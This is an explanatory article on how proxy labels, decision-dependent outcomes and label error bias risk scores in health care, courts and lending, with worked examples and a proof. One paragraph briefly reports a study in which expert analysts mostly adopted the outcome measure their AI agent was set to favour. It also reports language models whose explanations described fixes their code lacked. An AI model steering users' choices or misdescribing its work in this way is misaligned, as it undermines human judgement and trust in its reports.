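# Proxy variables and value choices in risk-scoring algorithms

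## How a risk score is built and where value choices enter

A risk score is a number that ranks people by the predicted chance or size of some future outcome and is used to help make a decision about them. Hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, courts use them when deciding whom to release before trial, child-protection offices use them to sort incoming reports, and benefit agencies use them to pick claims for investigation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in places whose courts used risk assessment tools.

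The information these institutions want is mostly missing from their records. A hospital has records of bills and a police force has records of arrests, but neither directly records need or crime. The people who build a score therefore choose something on file as a proxy, and they make smaller choices before and after that. Many of these choices look technical, but several determine who gets help and who gets watched.

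### From purpose to action

Suppose a hospital group has 300 places in a care-management programme, which gives extra resources to patients with complex illnesses, and 10,000 patients might qualify.

Before any data comes in, someone has to decide what the programme is for. It could aim to cut spending by identifying expensive patients before their costs rise further, to help the sickest patients, or to help those who would gain most. The last two groups differ because extra attention changes little for some very sick patients. Data alone cannot settle which aim to choose. The role of this choice is easier to see when the purpose is unattractive. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how some US colleges use predictions to set financial aid. A $20,000 scholarship that would have paid one poor student's full tuition is split into four discounts for wealthier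 applicants who would probably have enrolled elsewhere, and the college takes in an extra $240,000 over four years. The predictions of who responds to a discount may be excellent, but the objection is to the purpose they serve.

If the hospital group wants to help the sickest patients, its *target*, meaning what the institution wants to know about each patient, is medical need. The group then has to define need, for example as the chance of dying within a year, the number of illnesses, the amount of pain, or how badly a patient copes at home. The definition can change which of two patients comes first in the queue.

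None of them is likely to be recorded directly in the database, so the builders choose a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. (Some papers call it the "target variable".) Candidates include next year's cost of care and the number of newly diagnosed chronic conditions. Cost depends on how easily a patient can get care as well as on how ill the patient is, so builders who choose it have decided, perhaps without noticing, not to count illness that never produced a bill. They also choose a time window. COMPAS, a score used in US courts, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition treats minor and serious arrests alike and ignores any arrest after two years.

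Builders fit the model to records of past patients, and those records reflect the hospital's earlier decisions. Patients who received intensive care may have stayed well because of it, yet they look low-risk in the records. Researchers call such an outcome *decision-dependent*. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, express the problem in symbols. X is what the hospital knows about a patient, Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have had without the extra care. The hospital wants E[Y(0) | X], the average of Y(0) among patients with a given X. A model fitted to all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], which differs wherever the extra care worked. So the builders have to decide whether "risk" means risk without the extra care or risk under the hospital's past practice.

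*Inputs* are the information the model uses to compute the score, such as age, diagnoses and past visits. Detailed information costs money, and cheap information describes some people less accurately than others. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of employers who judge applicants by the reputation of their university. These employers overlook capable people from groups that seldom attend those universities, and could find them only by paying to assess applicants in more detail. Deciding how much to spend is therefore a question of fairness as well as cost.

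Fitting then sets the weight on each input so that the predictions come as close as possible to the labels across all the records. Large groups therefore have the most influence on the weights. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that if a few older employees excel at a job but have different backgrounds from their many younger colleagues, a model will tend to score the younger colleagues' traits more highly. Whether or not the builders count errors about the smaller group more heavily, they are making a choice.

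The model produces a score, which may be a probability or, as with COMPAS, a number from one to ten. Someone then chooses a *cut-off*, the score above or below which a person is treated differently. If there are only 300 places, the budget determines the cut-off. A court has no such limit, and lowering its cut-off means detaining more people who would have done no harm in order to hold a few more who would. A high score also does not determine which action to take. A US judge may release a defendant with or without supervision, set money bail or order detention. Staff may also ignore the score or recommendation. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and largely ignored it.

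### Two things called a proxy

The word "proxy" is used at two of these steps, with a different meaning at each. A *proxy label* is used in place of a target that nobody recorded, as when cost is used in place of need. A *proxy input* is information that correlates with a protected trait, as postcode does with race in a segregated city. Proxy labels are the deeper problem for hospitals, courts and welfare offices, because changing the inputs does not make cost a measure of need.

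Evolv, whose software predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped this proxy input because distance can track race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Other firms kept using distance. Barocas and Selbst call models that use such inputs "too good" because they predict accurately by picking up an existing inequality. They offer no rule for how closely an input must track race before an employer should drop it. A proxy label creates a different problem, since a model can predict the label very well even when the label is a poor measure of the target.

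The same fact can affect a score both as an input and through the label. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and train delays will make them late more often, and they will score worse even where they do the job better. Deleting every home address from the inputs could leave much of the problem in place, because the commute also affects the label, and other inputs can correlate with it.

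### Base rate and calibration

The *base rate* is the share of people in a group who have the outcome. *Calibration* means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. An invented example illustrates both terms. It has two groups of 1,000 patients each, a score with only two values, and hospital admission within a year as the label.

| | Group A | Group B |
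|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 patients, 60 admitted (60%) | 300 patients, 180 admitted (60%) |
| Low score | 900 patients, 90 admitted (10%) | 700 patients, 70 admitted (10%) |
| Everyone (base rate) | 150 of 1,000 admitted (15%) | 250 of 1,000 admitted (25%) |

The base rates differ, and group B has three times as many high scores. The score is calibrated all the same, because a high score goes with a 60% chance of admission in either group. Had only 90 of group B's 300 high scorers gone into hospital, a high score would mean 30% in B and 60% in A, and the hospital would be overrating group B's risk. (Calibration is one of several fairness tests, and when base rates differ a score cannot in general pass all of them.)

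Every figure in the table describes the label. If people in group B often stay at home when ill because the hospital is far away, their admissions understate their illness, and the table doesn't show this. Similarly, a widely used hospital algorithm looked well calibrated by race for cost, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

### The choice of target as a judgement

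In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article on US employment law that the *California Law Review* published in 2016, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued that there is at least as much danger in how builders define the label as in wrong classifications, which had been the main worry of data mining's critics. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" as something measurable, such as higher sales, shorter production time or longer tenure. Each is reasonable to want, but each may affect women, older workers or ethnic minorities differently. They thought the law gives limited help because it lets an employer defend a practice that predicts job outcomes, and finding predictors is what data mining is designed to do. In their testimony they added that an employer can still lose at the outset if the chosen trait has too little to do with the job.

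Samir Passi and Solon Barocas later documented people deciding what to predict at a large US e-commerce company. One of the two worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it wanted to improve the leads to keep the dealers as customers. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, but settled on a person whom the dealer could finance. Since dealers differed, staff planned to predict each dealer's financing decisions, but few dealers shared that data. Staff then turned to credit scores, which the company had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and common belief within the company suggested that loans were far more likely above a score of 500, so staff came to define a good lead as a person with a credit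 score over 500. Passi and Barocas call this series of substitutions a "chain" of proxies.

The project's successive versions would have treated borrowers differently. Predicting dealers' decisions would give nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but it would also repeat any prejudices the dealers have. The 500 cutoff would exclude everyone below it, though it might also send dealers some people they had tended to refuse. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is plainly better. Nobody at the company debated these effects on borrowers, and the choice depended mostly on what data the company had and what more would cost. The project stopped when the model proved little better than chance for people near the cutoff. This is a single car-finance project that never went live, so it cannot show how common such choices are, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in several other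 projects at the firm.

They also give three reasons why the choice of label matters for fairness. Groups may differ in the outcome itself, the records may be less accurate for one group, or the available inputs may predict the outcome less well for that group. Inaccurate records are the worst of these problems because the builders usually test the model on records with the same errors, so the test doesn't reveal them.

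Analysts now use language models for part of this work. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build risk scores in settings where past decisions had affected the outcomes. Without a hint, none of the first six models accounted for this in the child-welfare or health tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health responses. In 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the prompt specified what to predict, on what assumption and by what procedure, the success rate was 99–100%. Human review may not catch the failures. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Under suitable conditions, analysts can correct for the effect of past decisions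 by fitting the model only on people who did not get the intervention. There is no comparable method for choosing between cost and some other sign of need, and Zhang and Coston's experiment did not cover that choice.

The most useful vocabulary for judging a proposed label comes from the social sciences, by way of Jacobs and Wallach (2019) in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call the unobservable thing a construct and the method of measuring it an operationalisation. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and measuring it by income is an operationalisation. *Construct validity*, which they divide into seven aspects, is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure.

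Face validity is whether a measure looks plausible. Income looks plausible as a measure of status because it ranks a chief executive above a barista. Content validity is the extent to which the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Income falls short here because it would rank an artist with a fortune and a small salary too low. Convergent validity is agreement with measures of the same construct that have already been validated. Discriminant validity is the absence of a suspicious correlation with something else, so a measure of status that tracked gender perfectly would fail. Predictive validity is the ability to predict related facts that were not used in the measure. Hypothesis validity, which is closely related, is whether the measure supports substantive claims about the construct, such as that people of lower status have worse health. Consequential validity concerns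 what using the measure does to people. A score trained on arrests will probably agree with other scores trained on arrests, but that agreement is very weak evidence of convergent validity.

Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish two kinds of dispute that people confuse. People can agree on what need is but disagree about how to measure it, or they can disagree about what need is. The second dispute is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate it openly in those terms, because debating it in mathematical terms excludes many of the people the score will affect.

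### The case for using what is on record

Builders have to use some proxy for need because nobody can record it directly. A label already on file takes little effort to obtain, and anyone with access to the file can check the predictions against it. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care, who weighed validity against how well the model could predict the label, how simple the set-up was, what resources it required, and whether it would work in other places. Their compromises were often sensible. For example, one who worked on an online mathematics tutor could have measured pupils better by testing them more, but the tests would have taken up lesson time, and the stakes were low.

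In the same interviews, several participants set a firm minimum for predictive performance. One required an AUC of 0.7, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, and 0.5 is guesswork. They set no minimum for validity, and Guerdan and colleagues describe their standard for it as elastic. The study interviewed only 15 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so the pattern is suggestive at most. If it holds widely, a label is dropped when it is hard to predict but can be kept even if it doesn't quite measure what was intended.

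A recorded figure can still be wrong. The UK's Universal Credit benefit counted wages over a rolling month, so a person paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month and lose benefit as a result.

Still, an office without a score seldom weighs each person's need carefully. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an office would do without a predictive model, which is often to apply priority categories. In the allocation of US housing vouchers, those categories mix ideas about the deserving poor with local ties and health needs, and nobody has specified how to combine them. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that US discrimination law works better against algorithms than against people. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and a challenger can rerun it with altered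 inputs. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart because thousands of managers using their own discretion did not amount to one common practice. In 2025 a federal court described an AI hiring screen from the software company Workday as a "unified policy" and let a nationwide action proceed.

Kim and Eisler concede that plaintiffs rarely get the data they would need. Even a plaintiff who could rerun a score trained on cost would learn only which patients get low scores. To find out which of those scores are wrong, the plaintiff would need some record of illness besides the bills.

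## Why an accurate prediction of the wrong outcome misranks people

Suppose a hospital counts each patient's chronic conditions, and everyone agrees that the count measures medical need. The hospital's risk score, however, predicts next year's cost of care. Each condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost in group A but only $1,500 in group B, because patients in group B get less care for the same illness. The hospital offers a place in its programme to anyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more, and its predictions are always exactly right.

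| Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost, group A | Predicted and actual cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (qualifies) | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 (qualifies) | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 (qualifies) | $9,000 (qualifies) |

A member of A qualifies with four conditions and a member of B needs six, so a patient in B with five conditions ranks below a patient in A with four. The score is still calibrated on cost, since everyone with a score of $6,000 goes on to cost $6,000, and checking the predictions against the bills would reveal no error. The fault appears only when conditions are compared at the same score. Patients with a score of $6,000 have three conditions in A and four in B.

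Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn this comparison into a definition. Write Y for the label, Y* for the target, X for the inputs and G for the group. Let p = E[Y | X, G] be the best possible prediction of the label from the inputs and the group together. The label is biased if, for two groups a and b,

E[Y* | p, G = a] ≠ E[Y* | p, G = b].

Among people with the same prediction, the average value of the target differs by group. The prediction p is already the best possible prediction of the label, so no improvement to the model can remove this bias.

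A less accurate model would serve the hospital better here. Suppose the model uses the number of conditions but not group membership, and that patients with any given number of conditions are split evenly between the two groups. Its best prediction is then $1,750 per condition. For every patient with four conditions, that is off by $1,000, too low in group A and too high in group B. But the model ranks patients strictly by how many conditions they have, so members of both groups qualify with five. Adding group membership as an input would make the predictions perfect but move group B down the queue.

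Mhasawade and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic copy of the data behind the hospital algorithm whose scores hid a difference in illness between Black and White patients. They fitted one model of cost without race and another with it. Around the score at which doctors would consider a patient for the programme, adding race made average costs equal for Black and White patients. It also widened the gap in chronic conditions. (They assume that recorded chronic conditions are an unbiased sign of health, which is doubtful for patients who rarely see a doctor.)

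### Error that blurs the ranking and error that shifts a group

Many labels are a yes or a no, such as a diagnosis or an arrest. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the formula that links the two chances. Let p* be a person's true chance of the target outcome, m the share of true cases that the records miss, and f the share of non-cases that the records wrongly include. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then

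p = (1 − m)p* + f(1 − p*) = f + (1 − m − f)p*.

If m and f are the same for everyone and add up to less than one, recorded risk rises in a straight line with true risk, so the person with the higher true risk also has the higher recorded risk. With m = 20% and f = 10%, for example, true risks of 60% and 40% become recorded risks of 52% and 38%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. In a small dataset, chance can more easily reverse the smaller gap, so uniform error makes the ranking less reliable.

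More records reduce this blur. Menon and colleagues proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model the ranking will be correct, even with some kinds of error that vary from person to person. But the probabilities stay distorted however many records there are. If the records are wrong 20% of the time in both directions, nobody's recorded risk can fall below 20%, and a clinic that treats every patient above 10% will treat everyone. A clinic that treats the 300 highest-ranked patients avoids this problem.

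Now suppose the records miss 20% of true cases in group A and 50% in group B, with f at 10% in both.

| True risk | Recorded risk, group A | Recorded risk, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 18% |
| 40% | 38% | 26% |
| 60% | 52% | 34% |
| 80% | 66% | 42% |

The order within each group is still correct, but a patient in B with a true risk of 80% now ranks just above a patient in A with a true risk of 40%. Ten times as many records would make the 42% estimate more precise but no closer to 80%. A model that predicts the label more accurately will reproduce the table more closely.

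Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They changed some favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group's training records only, then tested the models on unaltered records. They mainly measured the gap between groups in the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model classified correctly. For a model predicting who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women rose from 8 percentage points with the original labels to 21 points when a fifth of the women's favourable labels were changed, and 55 points when all of them were.

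They also tested whether more data about the disadvantaged group would help. With the original labels, training on both sexes instead of on men alone cut the income gap from 21 points to 8. When a fifth of the women's favourable labels were wrong, including women made almost no difference. In six of eight comparisons with that much label error, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data. Only one of those six differences was larger than its standard deviation, so the experiment is better evidence that extra data doesn't help than that it does harm.

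The damage also depended on how well the inputs predicted group membership. In the COMPAS data and a US employment dataset, where the other inputs predict race only weakly, the gap did not grow significantly even when every favourable label was changed. The false labels there lowered the advantaged group's scores as well, much as the $1,750 average spreads the error in cost over both groups. One weakness of the experiment is that it treats the original labels as the truth, although in the COMPAS data they are arrests.

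### When another input makes the score worse

Builders often give a model every input they have. In *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), the law professor Julian Nyarko describes the usual thinking: "Let's just give the model access to as much data as possible." This is sound when the label is correct, because useless inputs get little weight. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that it can fail when the label is biased.

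Let X be the inputs already in the model and Z an input the builders might add. The simple prediction is S = E[Y | X] and the complex one is C = E[Y | X, Z]. Both predict the label Y as well as their inputs allow. The theorem compares their squared errors on the target Y*:

E[(C − Y*)²] − E[(S − Y*)²] = gain − 2E[Cov(C, Y* | X)].

The gain, E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)], is the amount by which Z reduces squared error on the label, and it is never negative. The covariance is taken among people with the same X, and it is positive if those who get higher predictions from the complex model have more of the target.

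If the average covariance is zero or negative, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so adding Z worsens predictions of the target whenever it changes them. If the average covariance is positive, it must exceed half the gain for Z to improve those predictions. An input that greatly improves the prediction of arrests is therefore worth adding only if it also carries a good deal of information about crime.

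The proof in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' supplement is short:

1. For any prediction P, expanding the square gives E[(P − Y*)²] = E[Y*²] + E[P²] − 2E[P·Y*].
2. Write this out for C and for S and subtract. The term E[Y*²] cancels, which leaves E[C²] − E[S²] − 2(E[C·Y*] − E[S·Y*]).
3. C and S have the same mean, namely the mean of the label, so E[C²] − E[S²] equals Var(C) − Var(S). The variance of the label is the part a prediction explains plus the part it leaves over. Whatever C explains beyond S is therefore exactly the gain.
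4. Among people with the same X, S is a constant equal to the average of C. So E[C·Y*] − E[S·Y*] is the average covariance of C and Y* within those sets of people.

A simpler test applies to a single input that enters the prediction linearly. Builders should leave it out if, among people alike on the other inputs, it rises with the label but falls with the target, or the reverse. They can check how the input relates to the label in their own records, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the target. The supplement also proves that adding inputs never increases the squared error if the label is just the target plus random noise unrelated to any input.

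To show how the signs can differ, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a small model of arrests. Every quantity in it has mean 0 and variance 1. Arrests depend on a person's behaviour and on how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood, each with a weight of 0.4, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, their formulas give these results for a score trained on future arrests:

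| Inputs | Squared error on future arrests | Squared error on future behaviour | Correlation of score with future behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.16 |
| Past arrests and level of policing | 0.835 | 1.140 | 0.03 |

Adding the level of policing improves the prediction of arrests but makes the prediction of behaviour much worse. The error for behaviour is 1.140, higher than the 1.000 that comes from predicting the average for everyone. This happens because the arrest model gives policing a weight of +0.370, while the best prediction of behaviour from the same two inputs would give it −0.076. That weight is negative because, if two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences.

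Their court-data example covers 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, using a number ρ for the link between arrest in a heavily policed district and reoffending among people of the same age and record. In their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if arrested outside such a district. Inside one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

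The simple model had the higher AUC for reoffending whenever ρ was negative, and the complex model had the higher AUC once ρ was sufficiently positive. These results don't settle whether courts should use location, because the answer depends on ρ, which nobody has measured. A court that adds location because it improves the prediction of rearrest is, knowingly or not, making an assumption about ρ.

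The medical example includes an outcome closer to a real target, chronic disease in the following year. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic hospital data to train two models to predict future cost. The complex model had 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographic details. The simple model kept only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places.

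Dropping 22 predictors improved a cost-trained score without changing its label. The comparison removed past spending and demographic details together, so we can't tell which of them made the score worse. It also counts only diagnosed diseases. Both limitations make the size of the improvement less certain, more than its direction, since past spending is the input most likely to carry differences in access to care into a prediction of future spending.

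### Outcomes that the decision changes

Unlike in the examples so far, the hospital's own decisions often help make the label wrong. Suppose one type of patient has a 60% chance of an emergency admission without extra care and 30% with it, and the hospital has always given these patients extra care. A second type has a 40% chance without extra care and has never received it. The records will show 30% for the first type and 40% for the second, so a model fitted to them will rank the second type as higher risk. If the hospital then moves the extra care to the second type, the first type's risk will double to 60%. The admissions may all be recorded correctly, but the hospital needed to know each type's risk without extra care.

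Checking accuracy after the score goes into use may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case involving radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre that has treated everyone decides to treat only those likely to survive six months, and predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

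Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the other half, whose tumours grow fast, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. When the centre stops treating the second group, the model's accuracy, measured by AUC, rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A model can also look less accurate when its scores direct an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none, because fewer of them then have the predicted bad outcome. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, with one yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have changed any outcomes.

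Some decisions make the outcome impossible to observe. A judge who detains a defendant before trial will never learn whether that person would have offended if released, and Liu and colleagues point out that the answer can't be found from the records alone. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Retraining on the cases with known outcomes does not solve it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a lender or court that keeps refitting its model only to accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the model it would reach with everyone's outcomes, even if its decisions never influence how people behave.

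The outcome that matters can be unknown for most patients in a dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients admitted after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, in many cases because doctors withdrew life support and the patient died. Earlier researchers often counted such deaths as failures to recover. A model fitted to those labels largely predicts when doctors withdraw life support, and a pessimistic score can then lead other doctors to withdraw it too.

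Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities to patients with unknown outcomes. Bringing a model closer to the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. The experts may be wrong, so their estimates cannot show which model is right. But the usual test, which covers only known outcomes, would not have revealed the disagreement.

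### Label error and treatment effects together

A decision can also change how well the label matches the target. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who has an undiagnosed heart attack if left out of a care programme, but who avoids the heart attack and is mistakenly diagnosed with one if enrolled. Each patient therefore has four possible outcomes: the target and label without the programme, Y*(0) and Y(0), and with it, Y*(1) and Y(1). The hospital wants to know Y*(0), but its records contain either Y(0) or Y(1).

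They looked for this effect in the synthetic hospital data, treating high cost as a sign of many chronic conditions and splitting both measures at the 55th percentile. Among the 48,332 patients outside the programme, 37% of those without many conditions had high costs, and 39% of those with many conditions did not. Among the 452 enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. This pattern is consistent with closer supervision generating bills. But the hospital chose whom to enrol, partly on predicted cost, so some of the difference may have existed before enrolment.

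Guerdan and colleagues' correction adjusts for label error and past decisions at once. It reweights the patients who got a given decision so that they resemble the whole population, and changes the penalty for each wrong prediction to offset the known rates of label error. It needs the following assumptions:

- Given the decision, the rates of label error are the same for every patient, and the two rates add up to less than one.
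- Each recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision the patient actually received.
- No unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either decision.

The builders must also know the error rates or be able to work them out. To work them out, they need two fixed points, such as a kind of patient who certainly does not have the condition and another who certainly does, or a reliable figure for how common the condition is.

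In a simulation with 60,000 cases, a model fitted directly to the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment reached 77% accuracy, the practical ceiling. The correction reached 73–75% when the researchers supplied the true error rates and 65–69% when it had to estimate them. A model that had perfectly recorded outcomes but ignored past decisions reached only about 61%, and it had stopped improving with more data by 50,000 cases. Accurately recorded outcomes are therefore not enough if treatment has changed them.

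The correction did worse on real data when a fixed point was wrong. When tested on records from a health insurance lottery in Oregon, some versions assumed that at least one kind of person was certain to be diagnosed with a chronic condition, but the highest risk the researchers found was about 85%, and the resulting estimates were poor. They could discover this only because they had the true outcomes, which a hospital using the method would lack. The assumption of equal error rates is a more basic problem because it rules out cases like groups A and B, where the same illness produces different bills. Guerdan and colleagues accept that this assumption can be unreasonable for the hospital algorithm too, and suggest combining their method with others that allow the error to differ by group.

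## Health care: cost standing in for need

The synthetic hospital data in these experiments imitate the records of real patients at a large US academic hospital, which used a commercial risk score to choose people for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the original records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted, and each patient's later bills, diagnoses and test results, which is more than outsiders can usually see of a commercial product. They considered the algorithm typical of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

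The extra care came from a care-management programme. Such programmes pay for dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments, so places are scarce. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but left out race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For other patients above the 55th, it sent the primary-care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

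The main comparison, covering 2013 to 2015, includes 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom the hospital recorded as White with no other race or ethnicity. All of them had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the differences between the two groups. About 71% had commercial plans, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

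At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of conditions is a crude measure, since it gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. But blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for diabetes. Those two estimates rely on results from other groups of patients, so they are less certain than the measurements.

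The programme might have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. As a predictor of cost, the score was, if anything, slightly too low for Black patients.

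Both results hold because the hospital and other providers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap shrinks to $1,144 when the specific illnesses are held constant, so the mix of illnesses explains about a third of it. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with late treatment.

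Comparing only average costs and scores would have hidden the problem. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and slightly higher average scores, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. But they also had 58% more active conditions, 1.90 each against 1.20, while their costs were only 12% higher.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending differed, but suggested several reasons. Poorer patients, who are more often Black, may live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or not know when to seek care. Race may also affect spending independently of income. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less, partly because of the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Obermeyer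 and colleagues put most weight on an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

### Changing only the label

To test how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same method and left out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

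| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did badly on the others. Although the models differed only modestly in accuracy, the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. These shares don't establish which label is right, because nobody knows what the share would be under a perfect measure of need. The argument for using the number of conditions as the label is based on the earlier finding that Black patients were sicker at the same predicted cost.

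For most patients, the original score only prompted doctors to consider enrolling them, so doctors had a chance to correct it. The patients who entered the programme made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. In a simulation that kept the same enrolment rate at each percentile of the score but picked patients at random, 18.3% were Black. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each percentile would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Ignoring the original score and enrolling the 1.3% with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

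Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their significance test (P = 0.83) is also consistent with doctors having corrected none of it. The comparison is an imperfect test of medical judgement, because enrolment depended partly on which clinic a patient attended and on rules such as a requirement to live outside a nursing home.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

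*Science* overstated this result in a short summary printed with the article, writing that dropping cost as a proxy "eliminates the racial bias". About a sixth of the excess remained, and the new label still included cost. The 84% also refers to how much sicker Black patients were at a given score, not to how many more of them would have got a place.

### Where the 46.5% figure comes from

The study's most striking figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, is not the effect of changing the label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, wrongly attributes the rise to relabelling the target from cost to a measure of illness. The study's abstract makes this mistake easier because it presents the figure as the result of "remedying this disparity" and then immediately attributes the disparity to the prediction of cost.

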